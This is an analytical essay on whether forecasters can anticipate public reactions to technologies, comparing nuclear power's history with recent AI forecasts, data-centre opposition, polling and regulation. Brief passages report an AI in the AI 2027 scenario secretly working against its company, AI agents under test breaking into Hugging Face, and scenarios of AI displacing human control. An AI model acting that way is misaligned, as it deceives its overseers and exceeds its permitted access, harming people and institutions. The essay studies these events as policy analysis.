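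Its remedies are more useful. One is to have experts score each assumption on questions such as how directly it has been measured and whether independent sources confirm it. Modellers then compare the score with how much the assumption affects the result. They should worry most about assumptions with weak support and a large effect, such as the cost of a breeder reactor decades ahead in the IIASA model. Such checks were still uncommon. Lo Piano and colleagues cite a 2018 review which found that only about 5% of studies using this kind of energy model assessed even the uncertainty they could fully quantify.

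Experts can score only the assumptions already in a model, so scoring would not have revealed that the public was missing from it. To find such omissions, Lo Piano and colleagues recommend a separate checklist called sensitivity auditing. It includes the question of whether the modellers have defined the problem too narrowly and left out the views of other people with a stake in it. At IIASA, people who lived near proposed reactor sites could have answered that question.

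## How far can such reactions be forecast at all?

Modellers who include the public still have to estimate what it will do. Several well-known arguments imply that they can't, because people respond to forecasts, nobody can know future discoveries, or nobody thinks of some possibilities in time. Nuclear power is a useful test of these arguments because a few people had described the coming opposition to it by 1963.

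### Forecasts that change behaviour

In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton published *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, an essay on why deliberate actions have results that nobody planned. People may know too little, or wrongly assume that what worked before will work again. They may want the immediate result so badly that they ignore the others, or feel bound by their values to act regardless of the consequences. Merton added that a public prediction about society, unlike a prediction that Halley's comet will return, can change what it describes. Marx predicted that workers would grow poorer as wealth became concentrated, and socialists who believed this helped to organise unions, which slowed the changes he had predicted.

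The Atomic Energy Commission's failure after 1963 had little to do with ignorance, because its own staff were discussing public acceptance. Andrews points out in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* that people often expect effects they do not intend, like a doctor who prescribes a painkiller and warns the patient not to drive. Merton's point about immediate interests explains the failure better, since promoting reactors was part of the agency's job.

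Forecasts affected the dispute over reactors. David Brower and his allies campaigned against the growth that utilities projected as well as against particular plants. John Simpson of Westinghouse warned about public opposition, hoping the industry would prevent it. If the industry had succeeded, his warning would have looked mistaken.

A forecast that people react to can still be correct. Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed this in 1954. Suppose a published forecast of F gigawatts provokes enough opposition to remove half of that amount from the 1,000 GW that utilities would otherwise build:

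outcome = 1,000 − 0.5 × F

A forecast of 1,000 GW leads to only 500 GW, but a forecast of 667 GW leads to 667 GW. At least one forecast will match the outcome, even after people react to it, whenever the outcome stays within fixed limits and changes without jumps as the forecast changes. To find that forecast, the forecaster has to know how strongly people will react, so the problem Merton described makes accurate forecasting harder but not impossible. The effect was probably small for reactors anyway, because most opponents were reacting to building sites, hearings and accidents, and few had read a capacity forecast.

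### Discoveries nobody has made yet

The philosopher Karl Popper made a more general argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the future course of history. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict scientifically what people will know in future, since anyone who could state a discovery in full would already have made it.

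This is a real obstacle for the imaginary physicist of 1896, who would have had to foresee the discovery of the neutron in 1932 and of fission in 1938. It is a much smaller obstacle for a forecaster in 1963, when power reactors were already running. Some later findings strengthened the opposition, such as the fault near Diablo Canyon and the conclusion that a molten core might breach its containment building. Nobody could have listed these findings in 1963, but Simpson predicted without them that public pressure would make utilities reluctant to build reactors.

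Popper argued against unconditional prophecies about whole societies, such as Marx's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought long-range prophecy works only for isolated, repetitive systems such as the solar system, which is why astronomers can predict eclipses. He accepted conditional predictions of the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place". Helga Nowotny's forecast that a serious accident would strengthen local opposition had this form.

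Popper's distinction between laws and trends counts more heavily against the official forecasters. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. Forecasters who extended past growth in electricity use to 2000 treated a trend as a law.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of when the evidence equally supported other theories that nobody had conceived yet. The evidence that persuaded people of Newton's mechanics, for example, equally supported the physics that later replaced it. Choosing a theory by ruling out the alternatives is reliable only if the list of alternatives is complete, and Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably missing some too.

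Virmajoki applies this argument to the study of the future, where forecasters also work from lists of possibilities that may be incomplete. The AEC's high and low cases of 1974, for example, left out public reaction.

The philosopher Stathis Psillos objects that modern theories are more precise and better tested than old ones, so the failures of old theories are a poor guide to the present. Stanford replies that specialisation and the way governments fund science now discourage researchers from exploring radical alternatives. Virmajoki's method, which builds on this reply, is to identify what caused a past failure of imagination and then ask whether a different condition today could cause the same failure. For example, the AEC, which had an interest in reactors, overlooked the public. An institute with no such interest could do the same if it employed only engineers and economists.

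Protest against a technology was already conceivable in 1896. In 1885 tens of thousands of people had marched through Leicester against compulsory vaccination, which most doctors supported, and in 1898 Parliament let parents refuse it on grounds of conscience. A physicist of the time could therefore have imagined crowds marching against atomic power, but could hardly have imagined a lawsuit over an environmental impact statement.

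The nuclear case better illustrates Virmajoki's other limit, the difficulty of showing that a conceivable future is plausible. He draws on Luca Tambolo, who found that imagined alternative histories of science tend to converge on actual science, because the people who write them judge each step by what they now know. Forecasters likewise judge possible futures by present beliefs about what can change. In 1963 the chairman of Consolidated Edison could point to a public that seemed to accept reactors, while David Lilienthal, who disagreed with him, had no example of a country that had turned against a source of electricity.

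Virmajoki also rejects the historian Niall Ferguson's rule that an alternative history is plausible only if people at the time considered it. In the late nineteenth century, some physicists wrongly thought that physics would undergo no more fundamental changes.

### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma about when to control a new technology. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, people at first know too little about the technology's effects to control it well. By the time they know enough, many people and institutions depend on it and resist changes to it.

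Only part of this fits nuclear power. The AEC published its study of a catastrophic accident in 1957, before the United States had more than a few power reactors, so a lack of knowledge was not the main problem. Late control was also possible, although very expensive, as Zwentendorf and Shoreham showed.

Collingridge thought that nuclear power was especially hard to correct because each plant cost so much and took so long to build. He wanted governments to prefer technologies that they could change cheaply after finding a mistake, rather than try to make better predictions. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, review his ideas alongside more recent concerns about accountability and public engagement, which could reveal objections while a technology is still easy to change.

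The dilemma also suggests when a reaction is likely. Most people do not object to a technology until they encounter it, so opposition tends to appear once construction is under way and billions of dollars are at stake. A forecaster could not use this to predict a date, but could expect the risk of a reaction to be greatest during the years of rapid building.

### Naming a reaction and giving odds

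All of these arguments are stronger against forecasts of a particular reaction, such as "a court will halt reactor licensing in 1971", than against estimates of the odds that some reaction will constrain the technology.

Suppose a forecaster can think of five ways in which the public might restrict reactors: a court ruling, a hostile regulator, a state law, a referendum, and a moratorium after an accident. Each has a 10% chance of binding, independently of the others. The chance that at least one binds is:

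1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

Anyone who predicted that a particular one of the five routes would bind would be wrong nine times out of ten, but would also be unwise to assume that none would. The routes are not independent, since one accident could lead to a referendum, a new law and stricter regulators at once. This overlap lowers the chance that at least one route binds, while routes that the forecaster has not thought of raise it.

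A single case can hardly refute a forecast given as odds. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of a reaction and none comes, the forecast may still have been good. Checking such forecasts means collecting many of them and seeing whether a reaction comes in about 30% of the cases, which could take decades.

### The record of long-range forecasts

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions from those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions of technologies' social effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technologies themselves. General technical expertise helped slightly at best, and expertise in the particular field did not help. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* notes that H. G. Wells foresaw atomic energy but apparently never imagined women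 going out to work in nearly the same numbers as men.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations as very likely by the end of the century. They wrote in the book that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates, but when Albright (2002) had eight experts grade the list, they judged only about 45% of the predictions accurate. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, compares these figures and concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident, though he adds that many of the predictions were vague and that there is no rival set of forecasts for comparison.

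One of the four worst-rated predictions was that people would use nuclear explosives for excavation and mining, the idea behind Project Chariot in Alaska. Elsewhere in the book, Kahn and Wiener expected utilities to build breeder reactors widely in the 1980s and 1990s. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were correct, because strong trends in cost and performance were already visible in 1967. In every other field, fewer than about half were correct.

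In a larger study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) checked 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead. She counted a forecast as successful if the event happened close enough to the predicted date, such as within three years for a ten-year forecast.

| Forecasts | Number checked | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| **By subject** | | |
| Population | 135 | 41% |
| Technology | 128 | 37% |
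| Energy | 32 | 31% |
| Economy | 91 | 18% |
| **By method** | | |
| Numerical trends | 80 | 48% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

Every major method did better than uninformed guessing, and forecasts for more than 20 years ahead were no worse than those for ten. But the comparison of methods is weak, because all the expert opinions came from one document, a 1964 study by the RAND Corporation. The energy sample is also small, with 10 successes in 32, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 49%. Mullins did not score forecasts of protest or regulation separately, so her results do not show how well people predict either.

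Scores also depend on the judge. An admirer of the futurist Ray Kurzweil scored a list of his predictions as 86% accurate, but the programmer Dan Luu checked the same list and scored it at 7%. He scored two other well-known futurists at 3% and 10%. Luu found that people did better if they knew a subject deeply and learned from their mistakes. This seems to contradict Wise, but Luu picked the successful forecasters from memory, which makes the comparison less reliable.

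The closest evidence on forecasting political events comes from Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023), who scored probabilities that people gave in 1988 and 1997 for events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Skill at long-range political forecasting therefore seems possible on some questions, but nobody has shown whether reactions to technology are among them.

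### Technology assessment

Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely effects, ideally before the technology becomes hard to change. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment for this purpose in 1972. By the time the office opened in 1974, American utilities had ordered every reactor they would complete that century.

One method Andrews describes is analogy. It works if the two cases are alike in the ways that matter, but people tend to choose analogies that suit their side. The nuclear industry compared reactors with coal plants, while many of its critics compared them with bombs. Andrews recommends asking people with different interests to propose several analogies. Around 1960, this might have led the AEC to compare reactors with fallout, another source of radiation that people could not see or refuse.

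Some assessments involve the public directly. From 1987 the Danish Board of Technology brought together small panels of ordinary citizens, who questioned experts for several days and then wrote a report for parliament. The early panels considered gene technology and food irradiation, and the gene technology panel met nine years before the first genetically modified soya reached Europe. Such panels can reveal what informed people object to and why, but not how many others will join a campaign or whether it will succeed.

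### Scenarios and lists of surprises

Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024), in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, propose writing one set of scenarios for a technology and another for the society around it, then combining them. To show why, they imagine that physicists had made the atomic bomb possible in the early 1930s. Germany and Japan might then have sought it during the Depression, and the following decades would have been very different even though the physics was the same.

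France, for example, built most of its nuclear plants to designs derived from an American company's, but came to rely on reactors far more than the United States did. A planner in 1965 whose scenario combined cheap reactors with a distrustful public would at least have had to write down what might follow. But the method does not estimate how likely each scenario is, so the planner could still have ignored that one.

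Marvel and May, in *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy*, start from a "no-surprise scenario" and consider events that would overturn it. They argue that energy forecasts fail mostly because of events outside their assumptions, such as the oil shocks of the 1970s and the later success of shale gas, which helped raise known American gas reserves by 35%. Kahn and Wiener had also used "surprise-free" projections, while warning that it would be surprising if several decades passed without surprises.

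A list of possible surprises can make forecasters too confident that it is complete. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, and asked how often each was the cause. When the diagram left out several major causes, people raised their estimate for "all other problems" by much less than they should have. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. Forecasters who list possible surprises should therefore give "something else" a larger probability than seems natural.

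### Reference classes

A forecaster can also start from how often public reactions have restricted similar technologies. No reliable count exists, and the rate depends on which technologies are considered similar. In 1963 a forecaster could have grouped reactors with other power stations, which had rarely met national opposition, with hazardous industries, or with nuclear weapons.

Early evidence can then adjust the starting figure. Suppose that 10% of new technologies meet a binding reaction, odds of 1 to 9, and that an early local defeat, like the one at Ravenswood in Queens, is four times as common among those technologies as among the others. The defeat multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. Both inputs are invented, but writing them down would let critics dispute each one, which they could not do with an AEC forecast that omitted the public.

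### Simulated futures

*The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) recommends experiments that put people in simulated futures and measure what they do. The simulations range from written descriptions to virtual reality and staged encounters with robots. Experimenters can vary one feature, such as a regulation, and see how reactions change.

Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge three difficulties. Today's participants may not behave like future users, the real technology may differ from the simulated one, and society may change in the meantime. For example, nanotechnology surveys 20 years ago asked about tiny mind-enhancing devices that nobody has built. The researchers therefore advise studying technologies that already exist as prototypes, and effects that are moderate and appear quickly.

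They suggest that genetically modified food might have been a good subject for an experiment, because companies and regulators failed to anticipate the public's concerns. That account of the failure is a little too strong, since the European Commission was already complaining of hostility to biotechnology in 1993. But an experiment might have shown companies how much people cared about being able to avoid the food.

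The sonic boom tests over Oklahoma City in 1964 were an early experiment of this kind, with real booms. They measured annoyance well but could not show that a physicist would organise a national campaign or that Congress would have other uses for the money. An experiment on reactors in 1956 would have had the same weakness, and it would have taken place before the fallout debate did most of its damage to trust in the AEC. Experiments measure how individuals respond, but whether a reaction constrains a technology also depends on organisers, courts and governments.

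### What rough odds can do for a planner

Even a rough probability can change a plan. Suppose a forecast says that a country will have 1,000 GW of reactors if nothing intervenes. A forecaster adds a 30% chance of a binding reaction that would leave between 100 and 400 GW, with all values in that range equally likely. The average for the range is 250 GW, so the mean of the whole forecast is:

0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 250 = 775 GW

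The median, which has half of the probability on either side, is still 1,000 GW, because the most likely outcome is that nothing intervenes. The 10th percentile is the level that capacity has a 10% chance of falling to or below. That is a third of the 30% chance of a reaction, so it lies a third of the way from 100 to 400:

100 + 300 × (0.10 / 0.30) = 200 GW

A planner who looks only at the median will see no effect from the public. The mean of 775 GW suggests a moderate shortfall, but that outcome cannot happen in this example. The 10th percentile shows a one-in-ten chance of getting a fifth of the expected capacity or less, in which case the country would need at least 800 GW from other sources. If a coal plant takes five years to build, planners need to prepare before a shortfall appears. They can do this cheaply by reserving sites and obtaining permits for other plants.

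The low figure matters even more for investments that are useless without reactors. Suppose the government must decide how many reactors to build fuel factories for. If u is the cost of being one gigawatt short and v is the cost of one gigawatt too many, the cheapest choice on average is the percentile given by:

u / (u + v)

If a surplus costs the same as a shortage, the government should build for the median, 1,000 GW. The best choice drops to 400 GW once a surplus costs more than about 2.3 times as much as a shortage. If it costs nine times as much, the best choice is the 10th percentile, 200 GW. The American government faced a decision like this in the 1970s, when it began building a huge uranium enrichment plant in Ohio. It abandoned the plant in 1985 after spending billions of dollars, partly because demand for reactor fuel had fallen far short of the forecasts.

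The forecaster does not need to know the odds precisely:

| Chance of a binding reaction | Median (GW) | Mean (GW) | 10th percentile (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 963 | 1,000 |
| 15% | 1,000 | 888 | 300 |
| 30% | 1,000 | 775 | 200 |
| 45% | 1,000 | 663 | 167 |

If one forecaster put the chance of such a reaction at 15% and another at 45%, both would still warn of a one-in-ten risk of 300 GW or less. Whether the chance is above 10% matters more, because a smaller chance would leave the 10th percentile unchanged.

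The example assumes that the 1,000 GW figure is right if the public does not intervene. The forecasters of 1972 could not have assumed that, since slower growth in demand caused most of their error. They would have needed a range for demand as well as a probability of protest.

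## Do forecasts of artificial intelligence allow for social reactions?

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) leave out the public, as the nuclear forecasts of the early 1970s did. But some recent ones include protests, hostile voters or institutions that are slow to change.

### Trend lines and growth models

The simplest AI forecasts extend a trend in what the technology can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates their time horizon, the length of task they can complete, measured by how long it takes a skilled person. A trend line for the time horizon is:

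H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) cites METR's finding that the time horizon of AI systems, the length of the coding tasks they can complete, doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. Over two years, the slower pace multiplies the horizon by about 11 and the faster one by 64.

This formula forecasts the device rather than its adoption, so it needs a term for public reaction only if people can slow the research. They could do that by restricting computing power, because companies train their most advanced models in very large data centres. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, August 2024) examines whether the computing power used for training can keep growing about fourfold a year. It considers four constraints: electricity, chip production, training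 data, and delays in moving data between chips. It does not list public opposition as a constraint, though opposition can limit the supply of electricity and building sites.

Suppose opposition to data centres cut the growth of AI companies' computing power from fourfold to threefold a year. After three years the companies would have 27 times their original computing power instead of 64 times, and they would reach 64 times about nine months late. Opposition that only slows construction therefore delays AI, and capping it would take something like a lasting national moratorium.

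Economic growth models ask how fast output would rise if AI could do most work. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, lists "rates of economic growth without historical precedent" among the expectations common in AI safety circles. A social response could enter such a model as work that law or custom reserves for people. Suppose an economy needs every kind of work in fixed proportions. If a fraction f of the work stays at human speed and AI does the rest s times faster, output rises by a factor of:

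1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

If people keep 20% of the work and AI does the rest 100 times faster, output rises 4.8-fold. Output cannot rise more than fivefold, however fast the AI becomes. This is a pessimistic case, since a real economy could shift towards the kinds of work that AI is allowed to do.

Some growth researchers considered regulation before 2025. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu assessed nine objections to the idea that AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive, but considered the strength of regulation a major open question. Like Goodman and Krymm, who wrote about reactors in 1975, they knew about the constraint but had no estimate of its size.

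### Protest in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario, published in April 2025, about a fictional leading company called OpenBrain. Its forecast for 2025 and 2026 relies heavily on "extrapolating straight lines" in computing power, algorithms and test scores, but it also includes public reactions to AI. In late 2026, 10,000 people protest in Washington amid fears about jobs. By July 2027, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove. The White House knows AI is unpopular but fears losing to China, so it continues AI development while offering job training and unemployment insurance.

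The reaction starts to matter in October 2027, when a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest AI may be working against the company. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and 20% of Americans call AI the country's most important problem. The government then puts its own officials on a committee that oversees OpenBrain. In the terms used for nuclear power, people voice opposition for about a year before a scandal makes it binding.

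Before the story splits into two endings, nobody in it tries to stop a data centre from being built. In reality, that became the main form of protest. Activists held 142 demonstrations against data centres in 42 states in July 2026 alone, according to a Reuters count that Fortune (2026) cites. Marches against AI companies were smaller than the one in the scenario. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes one in early 2026 that drew up to 500 people. Kokotajlo and colleagues correctly expected protest by 2026, but they expected it to be about jobs rather than data centres.

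Kokotajlo also wrote a scenario in August 2021 that correctly predicted sweeping controls on AI chip exports. Such controls are a social response by a government, so at least one forecast from before 2025 included some kind of response.

### Forecasts that start from society

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, classify views of AI by how much people think it could transform society and how much they think obstacles outside the technology will slow its effects. Many heads of AI companies expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to overcome these obstacles. Some of the industry's strongest critics expect this too, so they concentrate on slowing the technology. Others rely on the obstacles to slow AI's effects and want to keep existing institutions as they are.

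Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. For example, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find quicker ways to test the drugs.

The obstacles they list include "organizational inertia" and "political pushback", which pose different problems for a forecaster. A hospital's slowness to change its procedures is a case of weak demand, and past technologies give some idea of how long such delays last. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, use lags decades behind invention. A county's ban on data centres, however, is a social response, which can begin suddenly, and the list does not estimate how likely that is.

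In August 2026 Jedlička criticised two scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI. In one, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses. In the other, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government until institutions no longer serve them. Jedlička calls both "essentially technologically deterministic", because the technology drives events and society drifts towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Every feedback loop in the two scenarios makes matters worse.

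Jedlička suggests several ways people might change the outcome. They could organise for or against AI, countries could choose different policies, and individuals could resist because they feel their freedom is under threat. Jedlička also suggests that the expectation of superintelligence could cause a sudden break in society, a "social singularity", before the technology exists.

The scenarios do leave out organised resistance, but an argument by Kulveit and colleagues may justify the omission. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need citizens' work and taxes. If AI supplied both, protest would lose much of its power, and even a large reaction would have to come early to have any effect.

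### The fight over data centres

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year. That was about as much as in all of 2025. For the second quarter, the same group counted 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

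A narrower count by the firm Relae covers only projects that stopped altogether. There were 16 in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier, and the 16 represented about $64 billion of planned investment. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments refused seven of them and ruled out four through zoning, while developers withdrew the other five. Neither count shows what share of all planned data centres was lost, and some developers may build the same capacity elsewhere.

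States have been more cautious than towns and counties about restricting data centres. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on data centres larger than 20 megawatts in April 2026. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, saying she would have signed it if it had exempted a project at a former mill (Rockefeller Institute, 2026). By June lawmakers in 14 states were considering bans, though several attempts had failed (Route Fifty, *Data center moratoriums gain ground in states and cities*). In July New York became the first state to impose a moratorium.

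More than 100 local governments had enacted bans or restrictions on data centres by August, the law firm McGuireWoods reports in *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). Most local moratoria are pauses while officials write new rules, according to E&E News' *Coming to a county near you*. In September, even Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, voted to pause new applications.

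On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that they supported restrictions or bans in all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures, and several of its towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after calling for a moratorium (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). *'We're not for sale'* (AFP, 2026) describes anger across political divides. Campaigners in Europe planned two days of protests later that month, according to *Two days of anti-data center protests planned across Europe* (DCD, 2026).

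In May, Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) quoted Morgan Stanley analysts who thought public pushback was "emerging as a binding constraint" on data centres. It has been binding for the projects that towns have stopped. But the counts do not show that any company has had to delay a model for lack of a data centre, so the pushback does not yet constrain AI as a whole.

A forecaster before 2025 could have expected some of this. Amsterdam suspended new data centres in 2019, and Ireland's grid operator had effectively stopped accepting new ones around Dublin by 2022. Both acted because land and electricity were scarce, so these precedents suggested local limits more than a mass movement.

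### Opinion, mathematicians, courts and governments

American opinion of AI is poor and has been getting worse. In an NBC News poll of March 2026, 26% of voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively (Nolan, 2026, *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*). In a Quinnipiac University poll the same month, 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier (Financial Radars, *Anthropic, OpenAI Try to Ease Public Anxiety*). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that 64% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, while 5% expect an increase. Among experts, 73% are positive about AI's effect on jobs, compared with only 23% of the public.

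Public opinion was already hostile to AI in March 2026, four months before the best-known incident. Before 2025, some writers on AI policy had expected voters to take little notice of AI's dangers until there was an accident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026).

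On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, raised a different objection in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because its real goal is understanding. Companies continued to publish solutions to such problems that autumn.

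The American government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission restrict a model's market access and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover (*The EU can now inspect AI models*, The Next Web, August 2026). On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month.

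| Reaction | Did forecasters include it before 2025? | Has it changed what companies build or release? |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition to data centres | Not in the forecasts above, despite European precedents | Yes, it has stopped individual projects |
| Hostile public opinion | Partly, as the result of an accident | Only through votes on data centres |
| Fields medallists' declaration | Not in the forecasts above | No |
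| California's suit | Only as regulation in general | Too early to tell |
| White House commitments | Only as regulation in general | They change how companies check models, but have not blocked a release |
| European investigations | The 2024 law set the date for the new powers | Not yet |

### Heninger's comparison with reactors

Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the AI Impacts case studies of technologies that people held back, argued in 2023 that AI could follow the path of nuclear power. No American reactor begun after 1978 opened until 2023. In Heninger's account, regulators kept tightening the rules until reactors were uneconomic, while the rest of the economy kept growing. Someone told in 1978 about the coming gap might have expected it to result from a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state.

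Heninger concluded that ordinary institutions could hold back AI for decades without a global police state. At several stages of the supply chain, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work, so a regulator has few firms to watch. Training the largest models also takes a great deal of expensive computing equipment, which is easy to track. Not every country would have to agree, because innovation depends on a few clusters of skilled people that do not simply move abroad when regulation closes them down. Heninger added that most of the historical pauses had lasted about 50 years, so they are weak evidence about whether a much longer pause is possible.

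The history of reactors only partly supports this, because opposition probably explains little of the American shortfall. If opponents could not have stopped reactors without weak demand and rising costs, opponents of AI should find it harder to stop a technology that customers want and that is getting cheaper.

### Three Mile Island and AI incidents

Other writers have used the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island to predict how people would react if an AI system did visible but limited damage. It is only one case, but it suggests that the amount of harm is a poor guide to the size of the reaction. Earlier American reactor accidents had killed people and drawn far less attention. Three Mile Island came soon after the film *The China Syndrome*, and coverage of the accident took up 40% of the television networks' evening news in the first week.

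People can fear a technology without understanding it. In one poll, 36% of respondents thought the Three Mile Island accident could cause an explosion with a mushroom cloud. Opponents of reactors also had allies in the environmental and peace movements who could turn alarm into political pressure. "Unforeseen Social Responses to Technology" predicts that politicians will respond to an AI accident with poorly designed laws, because the technical problems are hard. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry set up its own body to inspect plants, which the paper describes as more effective than the government's reforms.

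The attack on Hugging Face partly fits this pattern. It physically injured nobody but had wide effects. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, names it as one of two events that made AI safety dominate public debate in September, along with the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone. The White House commitments cover six companies, not just OpenAI, much as one damaged reactor led to new rules for all the others.

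But the movement against data centres was well under way before the attack, and residents object mainly to the centres' noise and their use of electricity, water and land. Their aims differ from those of people who fear rogue AI. An alliance between the two groups would resemble the one formed in the 1970s between people worried about hot water in rivers and people worried about radiation.

### Payback, sites and rivalry

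One reply to the nuclear comparison is that AI pays back sooner. A reactor earned nothing during its long construction, whereas a company can train a model and start selling it within about a year. The company therefore has income and loyal customers before opponents have time to organise.

Delay is also less effective against data centres than it was against reactors. Opponents of nuclear power did the most financial damage by keeping finished plants idle, but opponents of data centres usually act when a developer asks for permission. The developer hasn't spent much by then, so it mostly loses time if permission is refused. It would lose much more if a court closed a finished data centre, because the chips would become outdated while they stood idle.

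But early income does not guarantee public support. Most Americans expect AI to destroy jobs, so by Juma's reasoning, rising profits for a few companies could strengthen opposition.

Another reply is that AI needs no site licence to spread, so a town that dislikes chatbots has no licensing hearing at which to object. People can use AI wherever they have an internet connection, and can download some models and run them on their own machines.

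Data centres weaken this reply because, like nuclear plants, they need land, a grid connection and usually a local government's approval. Dejan's *Invisible AI* (2026), which collects polls, reports that 71% of Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear plant.

The comparison is less close for the service they provide. A data centre can serve customers on another continent, whereas a power station has to be connected to the grid it supplies. A company that fails to get permission in Ohio can try another state or country, and people in Ohio can still use its models. Opponents would have to win in many places at once to limit AI itself. Some governments also do not want to limit its use. According to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026), New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, was promoting AI within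 the state government while supporting tighter oversight of data centres. Her position resembles that of the mobile phone owners who objected to masts.

The last reply is that rivalry between states will override public opposition. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins the AI race "wins", and in *AI 2027* the White House continues AI development despite unfavourable polls because it holds the same belief. But Cold War rivalry protected nuclear weapons much better than it protected nuclear power stations. Similarly, rivalry might protect military AI and the leading laboratories but not every commercial data centre.

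The analogy is imperfect because one data centre can serve both military and commercial users, which gives the federal government a reason to protect it. Congress could limit local vetoes, as it did for mobile phone masts in 1996. It could also stop construction, and after the November elections some leading Democrats in the House of Representatives urged a national moratorium on new data centres.
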